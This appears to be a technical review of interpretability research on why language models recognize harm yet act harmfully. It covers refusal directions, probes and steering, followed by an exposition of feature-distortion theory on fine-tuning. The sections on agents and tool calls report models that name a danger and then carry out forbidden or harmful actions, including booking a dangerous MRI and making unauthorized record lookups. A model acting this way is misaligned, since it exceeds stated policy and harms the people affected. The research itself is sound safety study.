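One proposed explanation for the knowing-doing gap is that refusal responds to only part of what the model represents. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tests this causally in OLMo-3 using pairs of similar requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about managing them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's internal state from one request to the other, at the token where the model is about to answer. The copied part covered between 1 and 16 directions associated with moral content.

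Two readings showed the effect. One was the refusal direction, and the other was a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. For each reading, the transfer is

R(k) = change from copying k directions / change from copying the whole state

| Moral directions copied (k) | Transfer for moral judgment | Transfer for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
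| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

The first three directions affected both the model's moral judgment and its refusal. Adding more kept changing its moral judgment but had no further effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction produced 33% transfer for refusal, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions together. In OLMo-3, refusal seems to depend on a narrow harm signal plus other information mostly unrelated to moral content.

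The difference between the two columns is uncertain. With only 42 pairs, a related estimate of the gap had a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The test also measured internal readings rather than refusals, and OLMo-3 rarely refuses based on intent. In a separate test with increasingly harmful intentions, it refused only about 17% of the most serious requests.

Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1, the transfer was 85% for refusal and 79% for moral judgment, while a single harm direction transferred only 59%, so refusal responded to the broader moral content as well. Refusal in Qwen2.5 responded to more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether it was as broad as moral judgment. Correlational evidence from gpt-oss-20b points to a narrow harm signal. A narrow trigger for refusal may therefore explain the knowing-doing gap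 in some model families but not others.

Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3 at different stages of training and concluded that its refusal mechanism develops largely in post-training. The directions for moral content had almost stopped changing by the end of pretraining, with a cosine of 0.999, and supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model.

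### Recognizing harm and producing it

A model can recognize harm and still produce it only if it is able to write the harmful answer. If both abilities depended on the same weights, recognizing harm might interfere with producing it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two abilities share weights in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, then set the top contributors to zero, except those that ordinary tasks also need. This removed at most about one weight in 100,000.

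In Llama-3.1-8B, the average harmfulness of the answers fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had written a compliant opening for each answer, so the model couldn't score well just by opening with a refusal. The model still labeled every harmful request as harmful, and the rating of its explanations fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5. However, it became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, labeling 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

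With its detection weights removed, Qwen2.5-14B almost always said no when asked whether a harmful request was harmful, yet it still refused 81% of such requests. This looks like refusal without recognition, the reverse of the knowing-doing gap. But the model also said no for every harmless request, so the removal may have damaged its ability to answer yes and left recognition in place. A probe on the altered model would help distinguish these explanations.

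In Llama-3.1-8B, Orgad and colleagues could not remove detection separately, because factual recall and the coherence of the model's answers got worse with it. Detection in that model seems to depend on general language ability. For any two abilities, no more than 3.3% of the combined weights appeared in both sets. In both models, however, removing weights important for refusal also impaired detection. The abilities are therefore separate enough to damage one much more than another, but they are not independent.

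These results are consistent with the idea that refusal blocks a harmful answer but leaves the model's ability to write one intact. Recognizing harm does not disable the weights that produce the answer, so if refusal isn't triggered, the model can recognize a request as harmful and still comply.

### From the request to the first word

Researchers have studied the steps between a request and a refusal in different models, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

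**The model reads the request.** By design, it has access to the whole request only from the request's last token onward. The language probe in Sarvam-30B showed that the early layers at that position still carry a good deal of surface detail. The probe doesn't show whether the model needs to discard this detail before it can recognize harm.

**The model represents the harm.** Probes and clustering show that a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests differ at the request's last token, but this evidence is correlational. The causal evidence comes from steering, which changed stated judgments in several models and refusals in Sarvam-30B. However, steering doesn't show that later layers depend on the signal the model produces on its own.

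**Attention carries information to the template's last token.** The architecture also requires this step, since only attention moves information between positions. Attention is split into many parallel units called heads, each of which can bring in different information. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal at the template's last token to many heads. The strongest accounted for 11.7% of attention's refusal-specific contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied about 38% of everything written at that position.

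Attention and MLPs seem to play different roles. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compared each component's output with the refusal direction. MLP outputs aligned with that direction to a similar degree on harmful and harmless prompts. Several attention heads aligned with it on harmful prompts, but their alignment fell to zero or below on harmless ones. On this account, MLPs push constantly toward refusal and attention determines whether the model refuses. The comparison is correlational, but the experiment in which halving attention produced refusals in Sarvam-30B is causal evidence for a similar arrangement in another model.

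*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a safety signal at the end of the template, where the tokens that open the assistant's turn separate harmful from harmless content in models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. When researchers reinsert these tokens partway through a harmful answer, the separation is clearer the longer the answer already is. This is also a correlation, and it doesn't show where the signal came from. The template's last token can attend to every word of the request, so in the bank-robbery example it could pick up "rob" and "bank" directly, without using the harmfulness direction at the request's last token.

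**The model generates its first word.** The experiments by Arditi and colleagues are the broadest causal evidence that a refusal direction affects which word that is. Two other causal tests narrow down the layers involved. In the three models that Orgad and colleagues examined, refusal depended on weights within five to seven consecutive layers, somewhere between the middle third and the upper half of the model. In Llama-3.1, copying harmful content into the state at layer 16 increased the refusal reading. Removing it consistently reduced the reading in earlier layers but not at layer 16, which suggests that the refusal was already determined by that layer.

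A reasoning model's first word starts its reasoning, not its answer, so its decision can still change after that word. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text into gpt-oss-20b's reasoning that argued for or against the harmfulness of a request. Arguing that a harmless request was harmful led to refusals in all seven cases, and arguing that a refused request was harmless overturned six of ten refusals. Yin and colleagues found that the refusal signal in some reasoning models drops abruptly at the template tokens that close the reasoning, just before the final answer. They traced much of the drop to a few attention heads.

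## Whether the recognized harm controls what the model does

Two possible explanations for the knowing-doing gap are that the information about harm disappears before the model chooses its answer, and that it remains but has little influence on the choice.

A probe reading from the middle of a model can't show whether the harm signal fades in later layers or remains there unused. For example, *SafeDepth* (2026), a paper on models that skip some of their layers to save computation, reports that 62 of 200 harmful requests registered as dangerous at layer 20 and still ended in a harmful answer.

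To test whether recognized harm controls a model's choice, researchers take two measurements at the point where the model chooses. They check whether a probe can still detect the harm there, then push the model's judgment toward "harmful" and see whether its choice changes. They also need to compare the effect with that of other pushes of the same size, because a small change means little unless another push could have caused a larger one.

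### The same action, judged and chosen

Chen and colleagues ran this experiment on three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B. In a simulated workspace, each model received a task, some facts and a set of software tools. One prompt asked the model to label a proposed tool call ALLOW or BLOCK. A matching prompt described the same situation and asked the model to choose the next tool call.

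The analysis focuses on calls that would work but that a stated policy forbids, for instance because an approval or someone's consent is missing, so a model can't be avoiding them because they are impossible. "Safety" here means following a stated policy, which is narrower than recognizing that something could hurt people. In 16 of 60 test scenarios, Qwen labeled the forbidden call BLOCK but still preferred it. Mistral did the same in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

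"Preferred" refers to a score, since the models didn't carry out any of the calls. The score is

m = ℓ(forbidden call) − log Σ exp ℓ(alternative call)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a call, and the sum runs over the alternatives. Suppose that the forbidden call has ℓ = −0.5 and the only alternative has ℓ = −0.8, so that m = 0.3. An intervention that lowers m by 0.1 makes the forbidden call less attractive, but the model would still choose it.

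To test whether the information gets lost, the researchers fitted a linear probe on the judgment prompts and applied it to the action prompts without refitting. They removed giveaway words such as ALLOW and BLOCK, and tested the probe on kinds of policy it had not seen. At the prompt's last token, the probe separated permitted from forbidden calls with an AUROC of 0.875 in Qwen, 0.840 in Gemma and 0.756 in Mistral. These figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the model's best-performing layer. Even at that layer, the probe misordered about a quarter of the pairs of permitted and forbidden calls in Mistral. Some information may be lost in the action prompts, but much of it remains.

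In a separate, easier test, the probe at Qwen's layer 48 ranked the action states perfectly but classified them no better than guessing at its original threshold. Adjusting the threshold raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on permitted and forbidden calls) to 97%. Anyone using such a probe to monitor actions would have to recalibrate it first.

For the causal test, they computed two directions in the residual stream from 180 training scenarios. The judgment direction is the one along which BLOCK gains on ALLOW fastest, and the action direction is the one along which m falls fastest. They added each to the state at the last token of the action prompt, scaled to the same length. Positive numbers show a shift away from the forbidden call:

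| Model | Effect of the judgment direction on the action | Effect of the action direction on the action | Ratio, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0020 | 0.0951 | 2.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.0017 | 0.0457 | 3.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.0007 | 0.0641 | 1.0% |

The judgment directions strongly shifted the models' judgments toward BLOCK but had almost no effect on their choice of action, and in Gemma the tiny effect went the wrong way. At other strengths, the judgment direction's effect stayed below 11% of the action direction's. The comparison favors the action direction, which comes from the same score that measures the effect, but it shows that a much larger effect was possible.

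A direction from one prompt might also lose its meaning in another, so Chen and colleagues put the safety judgment and the action in a single text, with "Safety judgment: BLOCK" before "Final action:". They then shifted the model's internal state just before the word BLOCK. This raised the log-odds of BLOCK over ALLOW by 4.2 in Qwen, 18.7 in Gemma and 6.0 in Mistral, but its effect on the later action was indistinguishable from that of a random shift of the same size.

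In this test, though, the word BLOCK appeared in the text whatever the push did to its probability, so the push could not act through the written verdict, the most obvious route from judgment to action. That route does work. Writing BLOCK instead of ALLOW into the action prompt lowered m by 0.10 to 0.15, more than the action directions had. Another test replaced the state before the judgment with the state from a matched scenario in which the policy was different. In Mistral, the action preference barely moved except in the 10 of 120 swaps that also changed the written label, where it moved by 0.13. The written judgment therefore has considerable influence on what these models do, while the internal state behind it has little lasting influence.

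A single average direction might miss other routes, so they also compared the 16 main judgment directions with the 16 main action directions. The overlap between the two sets is the mean squared cosine of the angles between the spaces they span:

S = (1/16) ‖U_Jᵀ U_A‖²

The overlap between the space spanned by the judgment directions and the space spanned by the action directions is 100% if the spaces coincide and 0% if they are perpendicular. It was 2.5% in Qwen, 3.3% in Gemma and 0.9% in Mistral, against 0.3% for random spaces. Judgment spaces computed from separate halves of the training scenarios overlapped by roughly 50%, so noisy estimates don't explain such low figures. In Mistral, an action direction worked just as well after its component in the judgment space was removed and the remainder was rescaled.

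In these three models, weak control over actions explains the mismatch better than a loss of information about the harm does. Control over the model's call and control over its explicit judgment are partly linked, but a change that improves one can worsen the other. In Gemma, the direction that made the forbidden call less likely also pushed the explicit judgment toward ALLOW in all 60 scenarios.

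### When agents carry the harm out

A model's scored preferences may differ from its actions. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks, and it determined the outcomes from the server's log. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the temperature of the hot tub as 40 °C. Another says that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The risk is apparent only when the two pages are read together.

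In a separate test, the models saw all of a task's pages together and were asked whether to proceed or stop. With written reasoning switched on, they answered STOP for 90–97% of the harmful tasks, and for only 9–15% of harmless versions that differed in one fact, such as a water temperature of 32 °C. When the same models did the tasks themselves, they carried out 18–51% of the harmful actions, and they had answered STOP to 81–89% of those. This comparison matches answers to actions task by task, so it doesn't hide which requests a model recognized, as an average would.

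Without written reasoning, the models recognized harm poorly. They answered STOP for 62–73% of the harmful tasks but also for 38–44% of the harmless ones, so many of their harmful actions can't count as cases where they recognized the harm and acted anyway.

Some agents recognized the conflict while working. In 81–87% of its harmful runs, one version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the conflict into its reasoning and then confirmed the action anyway. In one such run, the agent noted that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then booked the scan. Written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's choice, but in these runs it shows that the agent had connected the facts.

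Lost information also contributes to the failure. Zhou and colleagues paused runs at the last page before confirmation and asked the agent whether to go ahead. When the health record was on the booking site, the agent answered STOP in 29–45% of the harmful tasks. When the same fact had appeared in an email several screens earlier, it answered STOP in only 2–14%. The agents receive their earlier replies and actions, but only the two previous screenshots and none of their earlier reasoning, so the email had probably dropped out of their input by the last page. If so, the software around the model causes the loss, and a developer could fix it without changing the model.

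The position of a warning also made a large difference. When one sentence spelling out the danger was part of the user's instruction, 0.9–17% of runs were harmful, compared with 7–58% when it appeared in a colleague's email on the screen. Most of this difference remained when the user's instruction quoted the colleague's warning, so it depends mainly on where the sentence appears and much less on who wrote it. This fits the strong effect of a written BLOCK in the policy experiment.

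The gap is not inevitable, since all five configurations of proprietary models carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 never carried it out and completed 78% of the harmless tasks. But three of the five completed only 24–66% of those tasks, so they avoided some of the harm by failing to finish the work.

An agent that refuses in words may still have taken the forbidden action. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools for looking up sensitive records. They found 219 cases in which a model made a forbidden call and refused in its text, even though it had been instructed to check that each call was authorized. These refusals came in the final message, after the calls, so some models may have noticed the problem only when they saw the data. If so, they recognized the harm too late, rather than recognizing it and making the call anyway.

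### Naming a harm and helping with it

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) gives the widest range of figures on this mismatch. Bugaud tested five open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters on 140 scenarios from seven areas. Each scenario had an analytical prompt, which asked the model to identify the harm and recommend protections, and an operational prompt, which asked for help in causing it. One of the five models, Gemma 3 27B, graded all the answers from 1 to 5. A model-scenario pair counted as a mismatch if the model scored at least 4 for identifying the harm and at least 3 for harmful guidance.

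| Area | Operational answers with harmful help | Harm identified, but help given |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Elections | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labor | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

Because the analytical prompt states that there is a harm to find, a high score shows that the model can explain the harm, but not that it noticed the harm in the operational prompt. The mismatch rises with the amount of help given, so much of the range from 4% to 79% may reflect differences in willingness to help rather than in how well recognition controls behavior. Raising the grading threshold so that only answers scoring 4 or 5 count as harmful help lowers the figure for surveillance from 85.7% to 56.7% and for scientific fraud from 69.7% to 21.7%.

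Some of these cases could reflect reasonable judgments about how the help would be used. A model can recognize that workplace monitoring threatens privacy and still help a manager set up a lawful version, as a lawyer might. In the labor scenarios, the models helped with 84.4% of requests about monitoring workers and with none about exploiting migrants. In 81% of the operational prompts, the user claimed a role, such as official or manager, that might make the request legitimate. Bugaud also found that the models helped most in the areas with the fewest criminal penalties, though this pattern covers only seven areas.

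That defense is weaker for scientific fraud, since faking results has no legitimate use, and it fails wherever a prompt asked how to avoid detection. Bugaud has not released the prompts, so outsiders can't separate the legitimate cases from the failures. Proprietary models gave far less help, averaging 9.4% for surveillance and 16.4% for scientific fraud. Bugaud accessed them through a coding product with its own instructions and filters, which may explain some of the difference.

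A model's reasoning can help sort the cases. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a set of labels for harmful reasoning, distinguishes a model that acknowledges the harm and overrides it from one that argues the request is not harmful. Only the first clearly recognizes the harm and goes ahead anyway. The second model's argument may be sound, or it may be an excuse, as when the models in *Self-Jailbreaking* assumed that a would-be thief of card data was a security tester. A better test is to change one relevant fact at a time. If a model helps with monitoring that workers have agreed to but stops when the monitoring is secret, its help reflects a judgment about how the monitoring will be used. The spa booking is already a test of this kind. Mei has not accepted the risk, and neither of the two people who reviewed a sample of such tasks would have carried out the harmful version as asked.

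### Attempts to repair a medical model

If a model recognizes a danger but doesn't act on it, the obvious fix is to strengthen the internal signal while the model runs. *Interpretability without actionability*, from March 2026, tried four ways of doing this on 400 medical cases. It started from the finding that a probe detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reported only 45% of the hazards.

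A physician wrote half of the cases, and that half contains most of the hazards, so a case's source alone gives an AUROC of about 0.83. Source cannot fully explain the probe's AUROC of 0.982. At that score, the probe misorders about 660 of the 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case. Even if all of those errors fell within the physician's half, where 132 hazards and 68 benign cases make 8,976 pairs, the AUROC there would still be at least 0.92. For the real patient messages, which include only 12 hazards, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 0.70.

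The model's answers can also be scored by AUROC, which for a yes-or-no classifier is the average of the share of hazards it flags and the share of benign cases it doesn't flag. The model scores (0.451 + 0.844)/2 = 0.65 over all 400 cases and (0.470 + 0.676)/2 = 0.57 in the physician's half. This makes the gap about 33 points overall instead of 53, and at least 35 points in the physician's half. The source of the cases inflated both scores, so removing its influence doesn't close the gap. Better software for reading the model's answers would probably narrow it, since that change alone raised the detection rate to 73%.

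It is less certain what the probe learned. It used the model's internal states averaged over all the tokens in a case, and it already reached an AUROC of 0.964 at the earliest layer, where those states still mostly reflect individual words. Later layers raised the AUROC by less than 0.02, to 0.982. The text of these cases evidently contains enough information to catch far more hazards than the model reported. But the probe might catch many of them from telltale words alone, in which case its high AUROC would be little evidence of what the model had understood.

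The four repairs produced these results, with controls and different strengths where available:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Turning off random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Setting 20 hazard features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22, strength 1 (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
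| The same, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B is a model whose computation passes through 33,732 labeled concepts that users can turn up or down. Its best result with fixed settings unexpectedly came from turning the hazard concepts off. Changing random concepts worked about as well, so these changes were disrupting the model rather than correcting it.

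Adding a correction direction worked better. Both versions compute the direction by subtracting Qwen's average state for hazards it had missed from its average state for hazards it had caught, so they are nearly the same method one layer apart. At strength 1, the layer-23 version did no better than a random direction. At strength 10, it gained 15 detections overall but left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues had no random control at that strength because they ran out of computing time.

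Even this result may overstate the benefit of the push, because the direction came from the same hazards it was tested on. Both columns also count only hazards and leave out any new false alarms among the 256 benign cases, so a push that made the model recommend urgent care to everyone would get a perfect score.

### What steering can and cannot repair

Steering works well for refusal but poorly for most other failures researchers have tried to correct with it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong in a long chain of reasoning. A probe could identify these errors with only 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind of error. Liu tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved the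 model's accuracy, although the same code did change refusals. In the runs Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38–56% of the answers without making them more accurate overall.

In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering seven models along a probe's direction, at six strengths, corrected none of their invented facts. Six of the models had no chat training, and the steering affected only one position in one layer, so a more elaborate method might do better.

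The difference probably lies in what the model has to produce. Refusal is a stock response that fits almost any request, and pushing the model's activations in one fixed direction can trigger it. Correcting a wrong diagnosis or an invented date requires a different answer each time, and no single direction contains all those answers. Liu's related explanation is that the direction for reasoning errors lay mostly along the general difference between right and wrong answers, so pushing along it also disturbed the computation behind correct ones. The refusal direction hardly overlapped with that difference.

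When a request is harmful, a model's recognition of the harm can affect whether it refuses. In Sarvam-30B, strengthening the harm signal was often enough to make the model refuse harmful requests that it had previously answered, so its refusals depend at least partly on that signal.

Steering is unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that the same steering vector can help on some inputs, do nothing on others and backfire on others, and that strong steering degrades the text. Models can also recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic and found that in 3.8% of cases the model interrupted itself and returned to the question while the steering continued. The same tendency could undo steering toward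 safety.

Developers can limit the side effects of steering by applying it only when a probe detects harm. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) built such a system in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, and attacks succeeded less often in every type of model they tested. But the system did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired. A detector accurate enough to decide when to steer can also be used to block requests directly, so steering adds nothing to the defense.

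A detector is also useful where a refusal would be the wrong answer. Liu's probe could not correct the exam answers, but withholding the 40% it rated least reliable raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points. In a clinic, a person could review the withheld answers. For agents, a developer can put the warning into the text, where it has the most influence. A general instruction to check the screen for anything unsafe cut one agent's harmful actions from 50% to 28% of runs, and naming the specific danger cut them to about 2%.

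All of these repairs rely on a component outside the model to detect the harm or steer the model, and they stop working when a user with access to the weights removes that component. To make the model's own recognition of harm control what it does, developers have to change the weights.

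## Feature-distortion theory: why fine-tuning can do worse than a probe

Fine-tuning a whole model on a new task can change the representation it learned in pretraining, which a probe leaves intact. These changes can improve performance on the training data but worsen it on other data. The best-developed account of how this happens comes from image classification.

An engineer can adapt a pretrained network to a new task by freezing it and training only a new head, the final linear layer, on the network's features (the vector of numbers that the head receives). This is linear probing, except that the probe now does the task itself. Fine-tuning instead adjusts the head and everything beneath it. It can do worse than probing, even though it can reach every solution that probing can, and many more.

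Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that fine-tuning usually does better than a probe on in-distribution inputs, which resemble the training data, but often does worse on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from it in a relevant way. They attribute this to feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data and leaves features elsewhere unchanged, so a head that suits the changed features no longer suits the unchanged ones.

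### A model small enough to analyze

Kumar and colleagues prove their results for a model with two layers and nothing nonlinear between them:

f(x) = v·Bx

Here x is an input made of d numbers, B is a k × d matrix that turns it into k features, and v is the head, with one weight per feature. Typically, d might be 10,000 and k might be 100. The correct answers have the same form, y = v⋆·B⋆x, and pretraining has produced a matrix B₀ close to B⋆. In this theory, B₀ has "good features" if some head on top of it gives nearly correct answers for all inputs, familiar or not.

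The training inputs cover only part of the input space, say 5,000 of its 10,000 directions. Many combinations of v and B therefore fit the training data perfectly but give different outputs on inputs outside those directions. Which combination training reaches depends on the initial weights and on which weights it can change.

Training reduces the sum of squared errors. If eᵢ = yᵢ − v·Bxᵢ is the error on example i, gradient descent in very small steps moves the weights at these rates:

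rate of change of v = 2 Σ eᵢ Bxᵢ

rate of change of B = 2 Σ eᵢ v xᵢᵀ

Probing applies only the first rule and holds B at B₀. Fine-tuning applies both at once.

### Which features change, and why the head changes with them

Take a direction u at right angles to every training input, so that xᵢ·u = 0 for all i. The features of u are Bu, and by the second rule they change at the rate

2 Σ eᵢ v (xᵢ·u) = 0

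However long it runs, fine-tuning can therefore change the features only for directions that the training inputs cover. For a direction u that they don't cover, Bu stays fixed, but the model's output v·Bu can still change because fine-tuning also updates the head v.

A second fact links the head to the features. Multiplying out the two rules shows that vvᵀ and BBᵀ change at exactly the same rate, so their difference stays fixed throughout fine-tuning:

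vvᵀ − BBᵀ = v₀v₀ᵀ − B₀B₀ᵀ

The balancedness invariant prevents the head from growing while the features stay the same. The features outside the training data are frozen, so only the features inside it change to compensate.

### A worked example

Suppose each input is two numbers and the model has one feature, so that B = (b₁, b₂) and the head v is a single number. The correct answer is the sum of the two numbers, so the true weights are w = (1, 1). Pretraining has found the ideal feature, B = (0.707, 0.707), which gives correct answers everywhere when v = 1.414. The only training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 1, and v starts at 0.

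Probing changes only v, which must satisfy v × 0.707 = 1, so v becomes 1.414. On the unseen input (0, 1), the probe predicts 1.414 × 0.707 = 1, which is correct.

Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ but leaves b₂ at 0.707, because (0, 1) is at right angles to the training input. At the start, v² − b₁² − b₂² = 0 − 1 = −1, and balancedness keeps it there. With b₂² = 0.5, this gives v² = b₁² − 0.5. Training stops when the error on the example is zero, which requires vb₁ = 1. Combining the two conditions gives

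b₁²(b₁² − 0.5) = 1

so b₁ = 1.132 and v = 0.884. The model now fits its training example perfectly and predicts 0.884 × 0.707 = 0.62 for (0, 1), where the answer is 1.

The error arose because fine-tuning fit the training data partly by enlarging b₁. The head therefore stopped growing at 0.884, well short of the 1.414 that the untouched b₂ requires. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.884, so the prediction for the unseen input is never better than 0.62.

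The same two conditions show what happens from other starting points. All five of these runs end with zero error on the training example:

| Head at the start | Head at the end | b₁ at the end | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.132 | −0.884 | −0.80 |
| 0 | 0.884 | 1.132 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.132 | 0.884 | 0.80 |
| 1.414 | 1.414 | 0.707 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.941 | 0.515 | 1.37 |

The run that starts at −1 is the worst. Fine-tuning flips the sign of b₁ instead of the sign of the head, which corrects the prediction on the training example but leaves the prediction on the unseen input with the wrong sign. The training error doesn't distinguish this run from the one that starts at 1.414.

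### The theorem

The main result of Kumar and colleagues, their Theorem 3.3, is a lower limit on the out-of-distribution error of fine-tuning, and it holds at every moment of training:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · (A · H − ε)

A = cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) / √k

H = min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)²

φ² = |(v₀·v⋆)² − (v⋆·v⋆)²|

L_ood is the mean squared error on out-of-distribution inputs. Σ is the average of xxᵀ over those inputs. Its smallest singular value, σ_min(Σ), is above zero only if the inputs vary in every direction, including directions missing from the training data. w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ is the vector of true weights.

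The term ε is an upper limit on the distance between the pretrained features and the ideal ones. It is subtracted, so the guarantee weakens and eventually disappears as the features get worse.

A depends on the cosine of the largest angle between R₀, the set of input directions to which the pretrained features respond, and S⊥, the set of directions at right angles to all the training data. If even one direction in R₀ lies entirely within the span of the training data, the cosine is zero and the theorem gives no information. For randomly oriented training data, this has probability zero. The theorem establishes only that fine-tuning errs in some directions outside the training data, but Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the smallest angle could replace the largest, which would mean that it errs in all of them.

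H grows with φ, the alignment error of the head at the start. A random head or a head of zeros is usually far from v⋆, and standard fine-tuning begins with one or the other. (Refusal training normally keeps the head that a chat model already has, so the theory does not carry over to it automatically.)

The proof uses the two facts above. Features outside the training data never change, so low error there requires a head close to v⋆. A head that starts far from v⋆ has to move a long way to reach it, and balancedness then forces the features inside the training data to change a lot too, which causes errors there. The model therefore can't be accurate both inside and outside the training data.

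The worked example meets the theorem's conditions on dimensions once a third, irrelevant input is added. A is then 0.707 and H is 0.343. If the unseen inputs vary equally in all directions, the error √L_ood must be at least 0.24. The actual error after fine-tuning is 0.38.

As the pretrained features B₀ approach the ideal features B⋆, the ratio of probing's out-of-distribution error to fine-tuning's approaches zero. On in-distribution inputs, fine-tuning has the lower error whenever the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit the data and probing cannot.

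It is harder to say how imperfect the features can be before fine-tuning does better everywhere, and the direction of the imperfection matters as well as its size. Suppose that pretraining had produced B = (0.8, 0.6) in the worked example. Probing would predict 0.75 for the unseen input and fine-tuning 0.51, so probing would still be closer to 1. With B = (0.6, 0.8), which is just as far from the ideal, probing would predict 1.33 and fine-tuning 0.73, so fine-tuning would be slightly closer. In this second case, the error in the features and the distortion partly cancel. Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely in general but could not rule it out, which is why ε appears in the theorem with a minus sign.

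### Probing first, then fine-tuning

If the problem starts with a poorly initialized head, the obvious remedy is to train the head first. LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning) fits the head on frozen features, then trains the whole model from there. Practitioners had already used it as a rule of thumb, though not for robustness to unfamiliar inputs.

In the worked example, probing ends at v = 1.414 with no training error. Both rates of change contain the error as a factor, so they are zero when fine-tuning begins, and the prediction for (0, 1) stays at 1. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for any number of features, LP-FT has zero out-of-distribution error if the pretrained features are perfect, while fine-tuning from a random head never does.

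This guarantee is weak because it assumes perfect features. With perfect features, probing alone already gives the right answer everywhere, and LP-FT succeeds because its second stage, fine-tuning, changes nothing. That stage is useful only when the features need improving, and the paper, which calls its result a "first cut", does not prove that the error stays low in that case.

### The experiments on images

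The evidence for LP-FT was therefore experimental. Kumar and colleagues tested all three methods on ten distribution shifts, using image networks that were standard in 2022: ResNet-50 for most of the tests and a CLIP vision transformer for the ImageNet ones. In one shift, called DomainNet, the networks trained on sketches and then had to classify photographs, paintings and clip art. In another, they trained on satellite images of North America and faced images of Africa and Europe. The average accuracies were:

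| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. Most of the average gap comes from three of them, DomainNet and two ImageNet variants, where fine-tuning lost by 18 to 24 points. It lost by less than 6 points on the other five.

The researchers tested whether fine-tuning did worse because it had run too long and overfitted. They chose each method's settings, including when to stop fine-tuning, using out-of-distribution accuracy, which nobody can do in practice. Fine-tuning improved to 61.3%, but probing reached 67.1%. This agrees with the theorem, which applies at every moment of training. On the satellite images, however, fine-tuning overtook probing, 40.2% to 37.1%.

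They also measured how far the features moved. On Living-17, where a network might be trained on black bears and tested on polar bears, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. In-distribution features moved farther, as predicted, in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets. But on Living-17 they moved only about 13% farther, whereas in the linear model the features of perpendicular inputs do not move at all. Real images of unfamiliar bears overlap heavily with those of familiar ones, so a strict split between changed and unchanged features was unlikely. The results matched the prediction about LP-FT much more clearly. LP-FT moved the Living-17 features by 0.0011 in-distribution and 0.0009 out-of-distribution, less than a tenth as far as fine-tuning did.

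Fine-tuning was more accurate than probing when the theory's conditions weren't met. With features from an older pretraining method, which scored 10% worse on ImageNet, fine-tuning reached 71% on the unfamiliar half of Living-17, compared with 66% for probing. Fine-tuning also did better when the test images closely resembled the training images. It scored 92.3% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set built in nearly the same way as the training set, while probing scored 82.7%.

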